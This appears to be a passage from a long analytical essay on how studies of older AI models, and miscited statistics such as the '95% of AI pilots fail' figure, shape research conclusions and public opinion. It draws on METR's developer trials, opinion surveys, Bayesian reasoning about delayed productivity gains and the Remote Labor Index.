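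The gap also keeps growing after publication. By June 2026, the best model on Epoch AI's list, Claude Fable 5, was nearly 34 points above GPT-4o. A reader who found the article then would need to account for that entire gap.

### When one model stands for all of AI

Studies of older models can mislead only readers who don't know which model a study tested and when. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about AI or language models in general instead of the models tested. The odds of this rose by about 23% with each year of publication.

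A team might find that GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, makes poor diagnoses when it has no access to the web. A headline writer who reads only the abstract may not learn which model was tested or how, and may make the much broader claim that "language models fail at diagnosis." The full paper may also leave out important details. Many recent models can work through a problem at length before answering, which often improves the result, but only 21% of the full papers on such models reported whether this feature was on.

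The delay could have biased the literature against AI if researchers who reached negative conclusions had tended to use weaker models. Gringras and Salahshoor looked for this pattern and did not find it. The gap was 0.29 points smaller for negative papers than for positive ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Old models are therefore as much a problem for favourable findings as for unfavourable ones.

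### Randomised trials in medicine

Out-of-date evidence is a serious problem in medicine because doctors and regulators rely on published studies to decide what is safe. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) analysed 11,628 records from PubMed, a database of medical research. It found that the average age of the models studied rose from about 4 months in early 2023 to about 18 months in the second quarter of 2026.

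Researchers did move to newer models during this time. If they had kept using the same mix of model families as in 2023, the average model age would have risen to nearly 33 months. Switching prevented a little over half of that increase.

Randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment or tool, usually provide the strongest evidence that something works. The median trial in this collection tested a model that was 21 months old, compared with three months for the median preprint. After adjusting for publication date, Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimated that trials tested models about 14 months older than those in most other studies with original data. A different statistical method put the gap at about five months, which could be due to chance once they allowed for the number of comparisons.

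Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the use of older models in trials to the choice of model rather than the time that trials take. They found that 62% of the trials tested a model family that its developer had discontinued, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still under development, trials tested models no older than those in other studies. They conclude that trial teams could largely solve the problem by choosing newer models.

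The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, because only 22 trials tested a model family still under development and because long trials are more likely to end up in the discontinued group. For example, a team that chose GPT-3.5 in early 2023, when it was nearly new, and published in 2025 would count as having tested a discontinued model because the trial took two years. Excluding such trials removes some of the slowest ones from the comparison.

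Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials so that the team can replace the model partway through. This would keep the evidence more current, but a trial with 200 patients that changes models halfway has only 100 patients for each, which may be too few to tell whether the new model did better.

### METR's trial of experienced developers

Between February and June 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial of AI tools for programmers. It is one of the best-known careful studies of models that soon became old. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which recruited 16 developers who regularly worked on large open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had contributed to theirs for an average of five years.

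Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. The 246 tasks took two hours on average, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour. When they could use AI, the developers mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

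Setting the list of tasks beforehand avoided a weakness of some earlier experiments, which had counted lines of code or changes submitted. AI can increase both without getting more done, for example by writing longer code that does the same thing.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the experiment they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted even larger savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

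Screen recordings showed that with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but more writing instructions, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues thought the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects also contributed to the slowdown, because it left less for AI to add and included unwritten rules that the AI didn't know. They warned that these breakdowns had too little data to prove any single cause.

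Researchers at Google had found the opposite a year earlier. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, ran a randomised trial with 96 of the company's engineers and estimated that AI made them about 21% faster on a complex task, though with a wide margin of error. The Google engineers had the older tools, so progress in AI can't explain why they did better. The difference probably has more to do with the setting, since Google's researchers chose the task, while METR's developers worked on their own projects, which they already knew extremely well.

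METR published its paper quickly, on 12 July 2025, 138 days after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By then the next version, Claude Sonnet 4, had been out for seven weeks. Becker and colleagues wrote that their results did not rule out a benefit from future models in the same setting, and thought one might come soon if progress continued.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. In February, METR (2026) reported results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 new recruits, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

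Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the estimates unreliable. Many developers had come to depend on AI and refused to join a study that would make them do half of their tasks without it. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to put up with the inconvenience.

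A study can miss much of the time AI saves if developers hold back tasks from it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves no time on six of them and halves the time on the other four, so it saves 20 of the 100 hours, or 20%. If the developer holds back three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the researchers see only seven tasks and measure a saving of 5 hours out of 70, or about 7%.

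Some developers ran several AI agents at once and did other work while they waited, so they found it hard to report how long a single task had taken. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more. Because of this likely improvement, the first trial alone doesn't prove that AI slows programmers down. The 18% doesn't prove that it now speeds them up either, given the interval around it.

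METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates for the increase in the value of their work, at 1.4 to 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For instance, a researcher might build an elaborate chart in an hour instead of a week, even though the project hardly needed it.

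METR doubts even the lower figures, partly because of the first trial. Its own staff, who knew about that trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the measures of value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

### Findings that age and findings that last

A month after the first trial appeared, METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" the safest simple message, and much more robust than "AI slows down developers". The slowdown depended on what Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do in unusually large and familiar projects, while the misjudgement concerned people, who change more slowly than software.

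Iacono similarly distinguishes a model's age from what he calls claim currency, which is how well the evidence still supports a claim after the technology has changed. Claims in the same paper can age at very different rates.

| Type of finding | Example | How quickly it is likely to age |
|---|---|---|
| What AI can do | A model answers 68% of questions correctly | Quickly, sometimes with the next major release |
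| How a product behaves | Its speed, its cost or which requests it refuses | Whenever the developer changes the product |
| What kinds of mistake it makes | It is too confident when it is wrong | It varies, and the pattern may survive a better score |
| How people and organisations respond | Whether patients trust it, or how a clinic uses it | Often slowly, although it still depends on the model |

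Nobody has yet checked whether these proposed categories predict which findings survive. The METR result about self-assessment comes from only 16 developers. It is a reasonable warning about surveys in general, but not a reason to assume that today's developers are wrong by the same 39 percentage points.

Some findings depend on both the model and the people using it. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* discusses an Oxford University study which found that AI often gave people wrong health advice, mostly because of how they asked their questions. The participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT by the time Axios wrote about the study in early 2026, so the error rate may well be out of date. People probably still leave out important symptoms, but a newer model might ask about them, so the way people ask could also matter less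 as the technology improves.

The most direct way to find out whether a result still holds is to repeat the study, but this is often difficult. For *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), researchers tested four models for fairness and returned a year later, when three were no longer available under the same name or by the same route. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), researchers tried in August to reach the 15 models in their own study. Ten no longer responded, seven of them because of retirements on a single day in July. The researchers could still test newer models, but they could not run the old and new models side by side to separate the effect of a new model from that of a change in their methods.

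### What an older model's failure leaves open

A model's age is a good reason to doubt that its failures still apply, but it isn't evidence that a newer model would succeed. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the studies they examined, so nobody knows how many of the conclusions would change with newer models.

The ECI averages many benchmarks, and progress is uneven, so a higher score doesn't show how much a model has improved at a particular task. Iacono gives examples from OpenAI's figures. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, which were released less than three months apart, scores rose by 15 percentage points on one test and by 6 on another. On a well-known coding benchmark, GPT-4o scored 33% and GPT-5 scored 75%, though OpenAI also changed some of the testing conditions.

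Some failures also have causes that a more capable model can't remove alone. If an AI system breaks a software project's unwritten rules because nobody told it about them, a better model may infer more of them or ask, but it can't learn them all that way. If a hospital's records are incomplete, a better model still has to work with the same gaps.

People can also dismiss any unfavourable result by saying that it came from an old model, since almost every published study has tested one. This resembles the claim that a technology in the trough is always about to recover. Anyone who rejects a negative finding for this reason should be equally ready to reject a positive one, because a developer's changes can make a product worse at a particular job.

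A better response is to rerun a small part of the study on a newer model. Iacono recommends that researchers choose a few important cases in advance and try them on a newer model before publication. Others can do the same later, as researchers do when they give each new model the same set of real paid projects. Suppose an old model gave correct answers in 120 of 200 cases, including 30 of the 50 chosen for a rerun. If a newer model gets 45 of those 50 right, the improvement is much too large to be chance, and the old conclusion needs revising. If it gets 33, chance could easily explain the difference, so the rerun doesn't show that the problem has gone away.

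## How late evidence reaches public opinion

Few people read studies of language models. Most learn of the findings from headlines and colleagues, and add what they remember of trying a chatbot themselves. Their opinion of AI in 2026 can therefore rest mostly on a model from 2024. Some of the ways this could happen are well documented, while others are only plausible.

### Four routes from old evidence to present opinion

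A headline can omit the model's name and the date of the test. Some of this detail is often lost even earlier, because more than half of research abstracts state their conclusions about AI in general. The evidence that headlines then shape beliefs is less direct, because it comes from other subjects. In experiments published in 2014, the psychologist Ullrich Ecker and colleagues gave people accurate news articles with misleading headlines, and the headlines distorted what readers remembered and inferred. A missing model name probably misleads readers in a similar way, but the experiments did not test that.

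People may also try AI once, get a bad result and never go back. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey studied a similar reaction to a statistical forecasting program. People who had watched the program make mistakes were less willing to stake money on its forecasts, even when they had seen it beat a human. This is direct evidence that errors put people off, but it doesn't show how long the reluctance lasts, because the researchers did not test them again later with a better program.

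Many people know only the free version of a product, which is often weaker. In August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that before GPT-5's release, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of subscribers to the standard paid plan used its reasoning models on a given day. These models work through a problem before answering, so most users were judging ChatGPT by its quicker, less careful answers. This plausibly lowered their opinion of AI, but comparing free users with subscribers wouldn't prove it, because people who pay for a product usually liked it already.

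Second-hand reports are the easiest route to document because each repetition leaves a dated record. The best example is a 2025 claim that 95% of companies' AI pilots fail.

### Where the 95% came from

Challapally, Pease and colleagues wrote in *The GenAI Divide* (2025) that 95% of organisations were "getting zero return" on generative AI. They produced the report for Project NANDA, an offshoot of the MIT Media Lab that develops infrastructure for AI agents. Between January and June 2025 they interviewed people from 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects.

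The report doesn't explain how the 95% was calculated. It most likely comes from a chart showing how far organisations had got with two kinds of AI.

| Stage reached | General chatbots | Custom or task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Ran a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |

Custom tools succeeded at 5% of organisations, and the other 95% includes the 80% that never ran a pilot. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, pointed out in 2026 that a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded (5 ÷ 20). By the same arithmetic, 80% of those that piloted general chatbots implemented them (40 ÷ 50). The chart doesn't show what each percentage is a share of, but the report's summary describes the figures for custom tools as shares of all organisations, which supports Wiblin's reading.

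The report also defines success in two ways. The definition under the chart requires users or executives to have said that the tool had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. The one in the appendix requires only deployment beyond the pilot with measurable targets. A tool that met a modest target could meet the appendix definition without meeting the one under the chart.

Failing either test doesn't mean earning nothing, as Wharton professor Kevin Werbach pointed out in a post quoted in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (Raynovich, 2025). Werbach had read the MIT NANDA report several times without finding where the 95% came from, and he called on the project to release its data or retract the report.

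Challapally and colleagues measured financial returns six months after each pilot, according to their appendix. That may have been too early for large companies, which they report took at least nine months to get from a pilot to full implementation. They acknowledge that the short period could understate success. The six-month wait also means that pilots measured by June 2025 must have ended by December 2024, so the companies were using models from 2024 or earlier.

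The sample was also small. The chart's figures came from interviews with 52 organisations, and 5% of 52 is two or three. If three out of 52 randomly chosen organisations succeeded, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 1% to 16%. Wiblin's 25% is even less certain, because it represents about three successes among ten organisations, which is compatible with a true rate between 7% and 65%. The organisations were not chosen at random, so neither figure is a good estimate of how often pilots succeed.

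### How the claim spread

*MIT report* (Estrada, 2025), a Fortune newsletter, brought the claim to a wide audience on 18 August with the headline that 95% of generative AI pilots "at companies are failing". Estrada gave the sample as 150 interviews and 350 employees, more than twice the numbers in the report itself. Forbes and Inc. ran similar headlines. Few journalists could have checked the details, because readers had to request a copy of the report through a form.

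Zava (2026), in *The MIT '95% of AI Pilots Fail' Statistic Doesn't Hold Up*, blames headline writers for merging a finding about custom tools with a separate claim about organisations' returns, but Challapally and colleagues had already merged the two in the MIT report. They write in their summary that 5% of "integrated AI pilots" were earning millions while the rest had no measurable effect on profit, and they later call 95% the "failure rate" for AI in large organisations.

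The day after Estrada's article, the Nasdaq index fell by 1.4%, Nvidia's shares by 3.5% and those of the software company Palantir by 9.4%, according to Fortune (2025). Fortune attributed the fall in part to the report and to Altman's warning that investors might be in a bubble. The timing is consistent with this, but it doesn't show how much each contributed or rule out other causes. The broadcaster CNBC, cited by Futurism, suggested that investors were simply taking profits after a strong year. Another Fortune article argued that investors had been looking for reasons to sell. By Fortune's figures, the Nasdaq 100 ended August roughly where it had started the month.

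Several of the people involved had something to sell. Challapally and colleagues blame failed projects on tools that don't learn or remember, and recommend the kind of agent systems that NANDA supports. Raynovich's company sells a database of more than 130 AI case studies, which he admits favours successes. These interests make it more important that other people can check the data, though they don't prove the claims wrong.

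The 95% figure also influenced decisions, according to *How “95%” escaped into the world*, whose writer heard executives cite it when planning AI projects and investors cite it when judging risk. This is one person's account, but it is closer to direct evidence of influence than a count of headlines is. The article also concluded that the figure was "not reliable", in a passage reproduced in beSpacific's *How “95%” escaped into the world and why so many believed it*.

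People kept repeating the claim in 2026 despite such criticism. Hicks (2026) repeated it in June in *Why AI Transformations Fail*, as did James (2026) in July in *An MIT study found 95 percent of corporate generative AI pilots delivered*. On 2 November, Blake (2026) stated it in the present tense in the headline *Enterprise GenAI Pilots Fail to Move P&L 95% of the Time*. The article dates the report to 2025, but someone who saw only the headline would not know that the pilots had ended almost two years earlier.

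### Other figures that changed on the way

In a Deloitte survey (2026), 25% of respondents said their organisation had moved at least 40% of its AI experiments into production. In September, The News International reported this under the headline *Only 25% of enterprise AI pilots reach production, Deloitte finds* (2026), although the figure was a share of respondents, not of pilots.

The two statements are very different. If every organisation ran the same number of experiments, Deloitte's result would be consistent with anywhere from 10% to nearly 55% of experiments reaching production. The share would be 10% if a quarter of organisations moved exactly 40% of their experiments into production and the rest moved none. It would be nearly 55% if a quarter moved all of theirs and the rest moved just under 40%. The headline also left out that 54% of respondents expected to reach the 40% mark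 within six months.

Favourable statistics spread on weak evidence too. National Law Review's *Behind the 97%* (2025) questioned how researchers had reached the widely circulated figure that 97% of lawyers use generative AI for legal work.

Two reasonable surveys can appear to contradict each other if they define success differently. Wharton (2025) interviewed about 800 senior decision-makers at American companies between 26 June and 11 July 2025, as NANDA was finishing its research. Zava reports that roughly three in four saw positive returns from AI. A company that earned £110,000 from a £100,000 project would count as a success in that survey, but might not describe the effect on its profits as "marked and sustained".

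### What opinion surveys ask

The *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's annual review of AI, collects surveys by several organisations. The table adds two results from Pew and Gallup, which poll Americans regularly.

| Survey | Question or statement, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, August–October 2024 | AI will have a positive impact on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years | 23% of US adults, 73% of AI experts |
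| Pew, August–October 2024 | AI will have a positive impact on the economy over the next 20 years | 21% of US adults, 69% of AI experts |
| Ipsos, March–April 2025 | AI will reduce the time it takes me to get things done | 56% across 30 countries |
| Ipsos, March–April 2025 | AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks | 59% across 30 countries |
| Ipsos, March–April 2025 | AI products and services make me nervous | 52% across 30 countries |
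| Gallup, spring 2025 | There should be rules for AI, even if it develops more slowly | 80% of US adults |
| Pew, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about the growing use of AI | 50% of US adults |

The Pew question about jobs doesn't separate doubts about usefulness from fear of harm. Someone who thinks AI is useless and someone who expects it to replace millions of workers could both decline to call its impact positive. The second group may be large, since 64% of American adults in the same survey expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, which a technology that didn't work would be unlikely to do.

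Questions about time and productivity are better measures of perceived usefulness. In his interview with Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, Wiblin noted that 74% of experts but 17% of the public thought AI very likely to make people more productive. This isn't directly comparable with the Ipsos survey, in which 56% expected AI to save them time, because Ipsos asked people in many countries about their own tasks and didn't ask them to call the result "very likely".

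Americans don't generally dismiss AI as hype. Yam reported in September 2025 that 21% thought people were making AI a bigger deal than it really is, 36% thought the descriptions were about right, and 36% thought people were making too little of it. The last group may include both hopeful and fearful people, because someone who thinks either AI's benefits or its dangers get too little attention would choose that answer.

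Stanford's April 2026 report compared expert and public views on jobs using survey data that were already at least 17 months old. One round of surveys can't show whether the gap on jobs or the economy had widened, though coverage such as The Next Web's *Stanford’s annual AI report finds a widening gap* (2026) described it as growing.

A New York Times article, reprinted in The Star as *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much*, made a similar leap when it said adoption had "plateaued". It cited a Gallup survey from late 2025 in which 38% of employees said their workplace had integrated AI, about the same as a quarter earlier. One flat quarter is weak evidence of a plateau. The share of American businesses using AI, which the Census Bureau measures separately, kept rising over the following year.

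### Users and non-users

Yam reported Pew's finding that 42% of workers who use AI expected it to reduce their job opportunities, compared with 30% of those who don't. Americans under 30 use AI more than those over 65, and they are also more concerned that it will erode skills such as creativity. Both results suggest that out-of-date knowledge isn't the main reason people worry about AI, since those who use it would then worry less.

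Using AI may teach people how much of their job it can do. Or perhaps AI users tend to have jobs that are more exposed to it, such as programming or writing, and would worry even if they had never tried it. Pew's comparison can't separate these explanations. Either way, better information about current models could make people think AI is both more useful and more threatening.

Frequent users report larger benefits than occasional ones. In a US survey from November 2024, about 34% of workers who had used generative AI every working day said it had saved them at least four hours that week, compared with about 12% of those who had used it on only one day. Part of this difference arises because daily users have more chances to save time. The rest may arise because practice helps, or because people who find AI useful keep using it.

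When people who don't find a technology helpful stop using it, the remaining users can view it much more favorably than non-users do, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 100 employees try a chatbot and it helps 40 of them. A year later, 36 of those 40 still use it, along with 12 of the other 60. Then 75% of the users (36 ÷ 48) find it helpful, while only 8% of the non-users (4 ÷ 52) remember it as helpful. This doesn't mean that three-quarters of the non-users would find it helpful if they were persuaded to return.

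The same example shows how a first impression could become outdated. If a new model could help half of the 60 employees the old one disappointed, six of the 12 who kept using the chatbot would soon notice. The new model would also help 24 of the 48 who had stopped, but they would have no reason to find out. To measure how common this is, researchers could give a random half of former users a current model for a month and then ask both halves how useful they think AI is.

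Differences between countries are also hard to interpret. Stanford HAI reports a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries. In India, China and Nigeria, more than 80% of employees said they regularly used AI at work, and trust in AI was similarly high. In most of Europe and North America, about half said they used it regularly, and 40% to 48% trusted it. Trust could lead to use or result from it. The survey was online, and its Nigerian respondents were unusually urban and well educated.

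### An unusually unpopular boom

William Quinn, who teaches finance at Queen's University Belfast and co-wrote a history of financial bubbles, told The New York Times, "I can't really remember a boom with such active hostility to it." He said people had greeted electricity, bicycles and cars with hopes as well as fears, and that AI was perhaps unique in arousing so little enthusiasm.

Some polling supports him. According to Yam, when Pew asked Americans about the internet in 1999, 62% liked having access to so much information, though only about 40% were online. She warned that the comparison is imperfect because people chose to go online, while AI often appears in their email or search results without their asking. The questions also differed. For earlier booms, historians must rely on newspapers and letters, which overrepresent people with strong opinions. Railways also had determined opponents,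 including the poet William Wordsworth, who campaigned in 1844 against a line to Windermere in the Lake District.

If Quinn is right, AI only partly fits the usual account of a hype cycle. Investors have had very high expectations, but the public never shared their excitement to the same degree, so public hostility isn't a sign that an earlier enthusiasm has collapsed. Ordinary people also have less to gain directly from this boom. Many Victorians of modest means could put down a deposit on a railway share, whereas several of the best-known AI companies were still privately owned in 2025.

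Some of the hostility has little to do with evidence about performance. Residents object to the noise of data centres and the lack of local jobs. In a survey by the communications firm Edelman, published in January 2026, two-thirds of low-income Americans expected generative AI to leave people like them behind. Telling these people what the latest model can do would not answer their concerns. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, addressed these concerns more directly when he said that AI would lose "social permission" to use so much energy unless it improved people's lives.

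### Underestimating exponential growth

People may also misjudge AI because they are bad at predicting exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor each period. In a 1975 study, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked what it would be five years later. Continuing the pattern gives about 22,000, but in tests like this it was not unusual for two-thirds of people to give less than a tenth of the right answer. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand did not help.

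Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast found the same bias in March 2020, when Americans thought of the spread of COVID-19 as roughly linear. This time instruction helped. People the researchers had warned about the mistake gave higher estimates and were more willing to support social distancing.

How far this applies to AI depends on the measure. METR estimated in March 2025 that the length of software tasks that leading models could complete with 50% success had been doubling about every seven months. If leading models have gone from half-hour to one-hour tasks in the past seven months, six more doublings would bring them to 64-hour tasks in three and a half years. Someone who expected another half hour every seven months would predict four hours. By contrast, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has recently risen by about the same number of points each year, so a straight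 line predicts it well.

Experiments on how people extend trends gave participants the numbers to work from. Few members of the public have seen a chart of AI progress, so many may be judging from an old impression rather than extending a trend badly. People can also overestimate growth, as telecoms companies did with internet traffic in the 1990s.

Stanford HAI reports that when the public and AI experts gave different forecasts of AI's capabilities, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. For example, the public's median forecast was that generative AI would assist with 10% of American working hours by 2030, compared with 18% for the experts. This difference doesn't show that the public is wrong, but it is consistent with exponential growth bias, a tendency to underestimate exponential growth. That bias can't explain why the public also gave higher forecasts than the experts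 for AI's electricity use and for its chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous math problems.

### When doubt is justified

People who say that AI does little for them may be right. A roofer spends most of the day on work that a chatbot can't do, and a nurse may be waiting for her hospital to approve a system that works with its records. Their experience is better evidence of how useful AI is in their jobs than a benchmark score is. In a Pew survey, 24% of the public expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 76% of experts. The experts were authors and speakers at AI conferences, whose work is unusually well suited to AI. Wiblin, who uses AI for hours every day, said that he and other insiders were "completely out of touch" with how the public felt.

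Industry claims can mislead people at least as badly as old studies. OpenAI (2025) said that users at its business customers reported saving 40 to 60 minutes a day, or more than three hours in a five-day week. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, American employees, including those who never used AI, spent an average of only 1.8 hours a week using it. Both figures could be accurate, because OpenAI was describing its own customers, but anyone who applied its claim to all workers would greatly exaggerate the savings. Users can also misjudge the time they save, as the developers in METR's first trial did.

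Exaggerated promises may even make old evidence more persuasive. If a manager promises that AI will save an employee an hour a day and it saves ten minutes, the employee still benefits but has good reason to believe a headline about failing pilots. To find out whether old evidence or exaggerated promises mislead people more, researchers could randomly assign people to read the 95% headline, read OpenAI's claim, or try a current model on their own work. They could then ask everyone how much time they expect AI to save them and compare the answers with the time it saves them over the next month.

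## How much a lack of visible gains proves

Four years after ChatGPT's release, economists still disagree about whether AI has raised national productivity. The more likely it is that useful AI would have produced clear gains by now, the more their absence suggests that AI isn't useful.

### The probability that a technology is useful

Let F(t) be the probability that a useful technology has shown visible gains by year t, and suppose that a useless one never shows any. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability after new evidence, then gives:

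odds of usefulness after seeing no gains = earlier odds × (1 − F(t))

Odds of 1 are the same as a probability of 50%. The table starts from there and uses illustrative values of F.

| Years without visible gains | F | Odds of usefulness | Probability of usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 47% |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 38% |
| 12 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 17% |

Four years without gains should barely change anyone's mind, but twelve years should change it a lot. After twelve years, someone who began 80% confident would still be at 44%, while someone who began at 40%, The Economist's rate of recovery from the trough, would be at 12%.

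Nobody knows the true values of F, the probability that gains would be visible by a given year if AI is useful. Peng's estimate that computers took eight years to produce significant gains suggests a low value at year four, but AI could be faster. Suppose someone gives AI a 50% chance of being useful and thinks a slow timetable (F = 0.1 at year four) and a fast one (F = 0.8) are equally likely. The average F is 0.45, so four years without visible gains would lower the probability that AI is useful from 50% to about 35%. If AI is useful, the probability that the timetable is slow would rise from 50% to 82%.

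F also depends on what people predicted. Anyone who predicted in 2023 that AI would double output per worker within three years should have put F at 0.9 or higher by year four. The lack of such a gain lowers the probability that they were right from 50% to 9% or less. It barely lowers the probability for someone who predicted a 10% gain over fifteen years. Supporters who made the first prediction don't make it any more likely to be right by switching to the second.

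### When useless technologies appear to bring gains

A useless technology can appear to bring gains, because productivity can rise for unrelated reasons and employees can report savings they never made. Let F(t) be the probability that a useful technology appears to have brought gains by year t, and G(t) the same probability for a useless one. Seeing no gains by year t multiplies the odds that the technology is useful by (1 − F(t)) ÷ (1 − G(t)).

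If F is 0.8 and G is 0.3 at year twelve, the multiplier is 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.29, and the probability falls from 50% to 22%, rather than to the 17% it would reach if G were 0. If both are 0.1 at year four, the multiplier is 1, so the lack of gains leaves the probability at 50%.

Apparent gains also become less convincing. They multiply the odds by F ÷ G, which raises the probability from 50% to 73% at year twelve. If useless technologies never appeared to bring gains, the probability would rise to 100%. This is one reason a single strong quarter for American productivity can't settle the dispute about AI.

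### Whether delay can excuse any failure

Critics object that "the gains are delayed" can excuse any failure. A supporter can say at year four that the gains will come by year eight, and at year eight that they will come by year twelve. In effect, the supporter resets F to 0.1 at each deadline and keeps the probability of usefulness at 47%. Someone who committed to the values in the table would be down to 17% by year twelve.

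Critics can make their own position just as hard to refute by attributing every gain to something other than AI. This amounts to setting G equal to F, so no result could count in AI's favour.

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, has a different objection to the productivity J-curve. He thinks time and investment aren't enough, because gains also depend on institutions and incentives such as competition and regulation (Hazan, *Does AI Really Boost Productivity?*, 2026). The productivity surge from personal computers and the internet lasted barely a decade and was largely confined to the United States.

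If Frey is right, F may level off far below 1 in some countries. Suppose it never rises above 0.3 in a country where established firms face little competition. Twenty years without gains there would lower the probability that the technology is useful from 50% to only 41%, because the country may be using it badly. National productivity figures would then be a poor test of the claim that gains are delayed.

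### What a real delay predicts

A useful technology with delayed gains should still look different from a useless one in the meantime. If the delay is real, then:

- people keep using the technology after the novelty has worn off;
- customers renew their contracts at full price, and many buy more;
- firms spend money on training and redesigning work;
- firms that have reorganised see gains before other firms do.

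Suppose that after four years most customers would be renewing in 90% of cases where a technology was useful but slow to produce gains, and in 40% of cases where it was useless. If most customers renewed, the odds that the technology was useful would be multiplied by 0.9 ÷ 0.4, raising the probability from 47% to 67%. If most cancelled, it would fall to 13%. Renewals at year four are therefore a strong test of the delay explanation, even if national gains aren't due until year twelve. Continued use and renewals aren't two separate pieces of evidence, though, because the people who use a product are the ones who renew it.

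The evidence on use is fairly good. Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled. The same issue noted that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding was rising fast, although a developer using its own tools is not a typical customer. The rise in abandoned pilot projects in 2025 points the other way. Spending on reorganisation also looks low compared with the computer era, although official figures miss much of it.

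Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. This fits the last prediction of the delay explanation, but these companies had all chosen to buy Claude, and reorganising might have helped them even without Claude.

A better test would compare four groups of similar firms. Suppose output per worker rises by 1% in firms that only adopt AI, by 4% in firms that only reorganise and by 12% in firms that do both, while firms that do neither see no change. The separate effects add up to 5%, so the other seven percentage points come from combining the two. If the combined gain were only 5%, AI would not be making reorganisation any more valuable.

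### Experiments on single tasks

Researchers can measure AI's effect on a task long before it could appear in national statistics. Hazan describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. An AI assistant raised the number of problems the agents solved per hour by 14% on average and by 35% for the least experienced, but hardly helped the most experienced. This is strong evidence that AI can be useful in at least one kind of job, even if no gain is visible in the national figures.

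Gains on a task can shrink before they show up in the employer's accounts. According to Hazan, a 2026 study by the software company Workday found that reviewing, correcting and verifying AI output took up 37% to 40% of the time that AI appeared to save. An apparent saving of ten hours would therefore be an actual saving of about six.

A narrow experiment can also miss harm. In a trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, GPT-4 made them faster and improved their work on tasks that suited it. On a task that didn't suit it, consultants using GPT-4 were less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

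### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can complete whole projects without human help. It uses 240 projects in fields such as architecture, video production and data analysis. Professionals had already completed the projects, taking a median of 11.5 hours and charging a median of $200. Each agent receives the client's instructions and files and has to produce the finished work.

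Three people compare the agent's work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if two or more of them judge that its work fulfills the instructions at least as well as the professional's and that a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Those six were mostly cheap, together worth 1.2% of what the professionals had charged for all 240.

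In 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a best result of 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5. On 9 November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 8 November, a reader commenting on an Epoch AI article still cited 2.5% as the best result.

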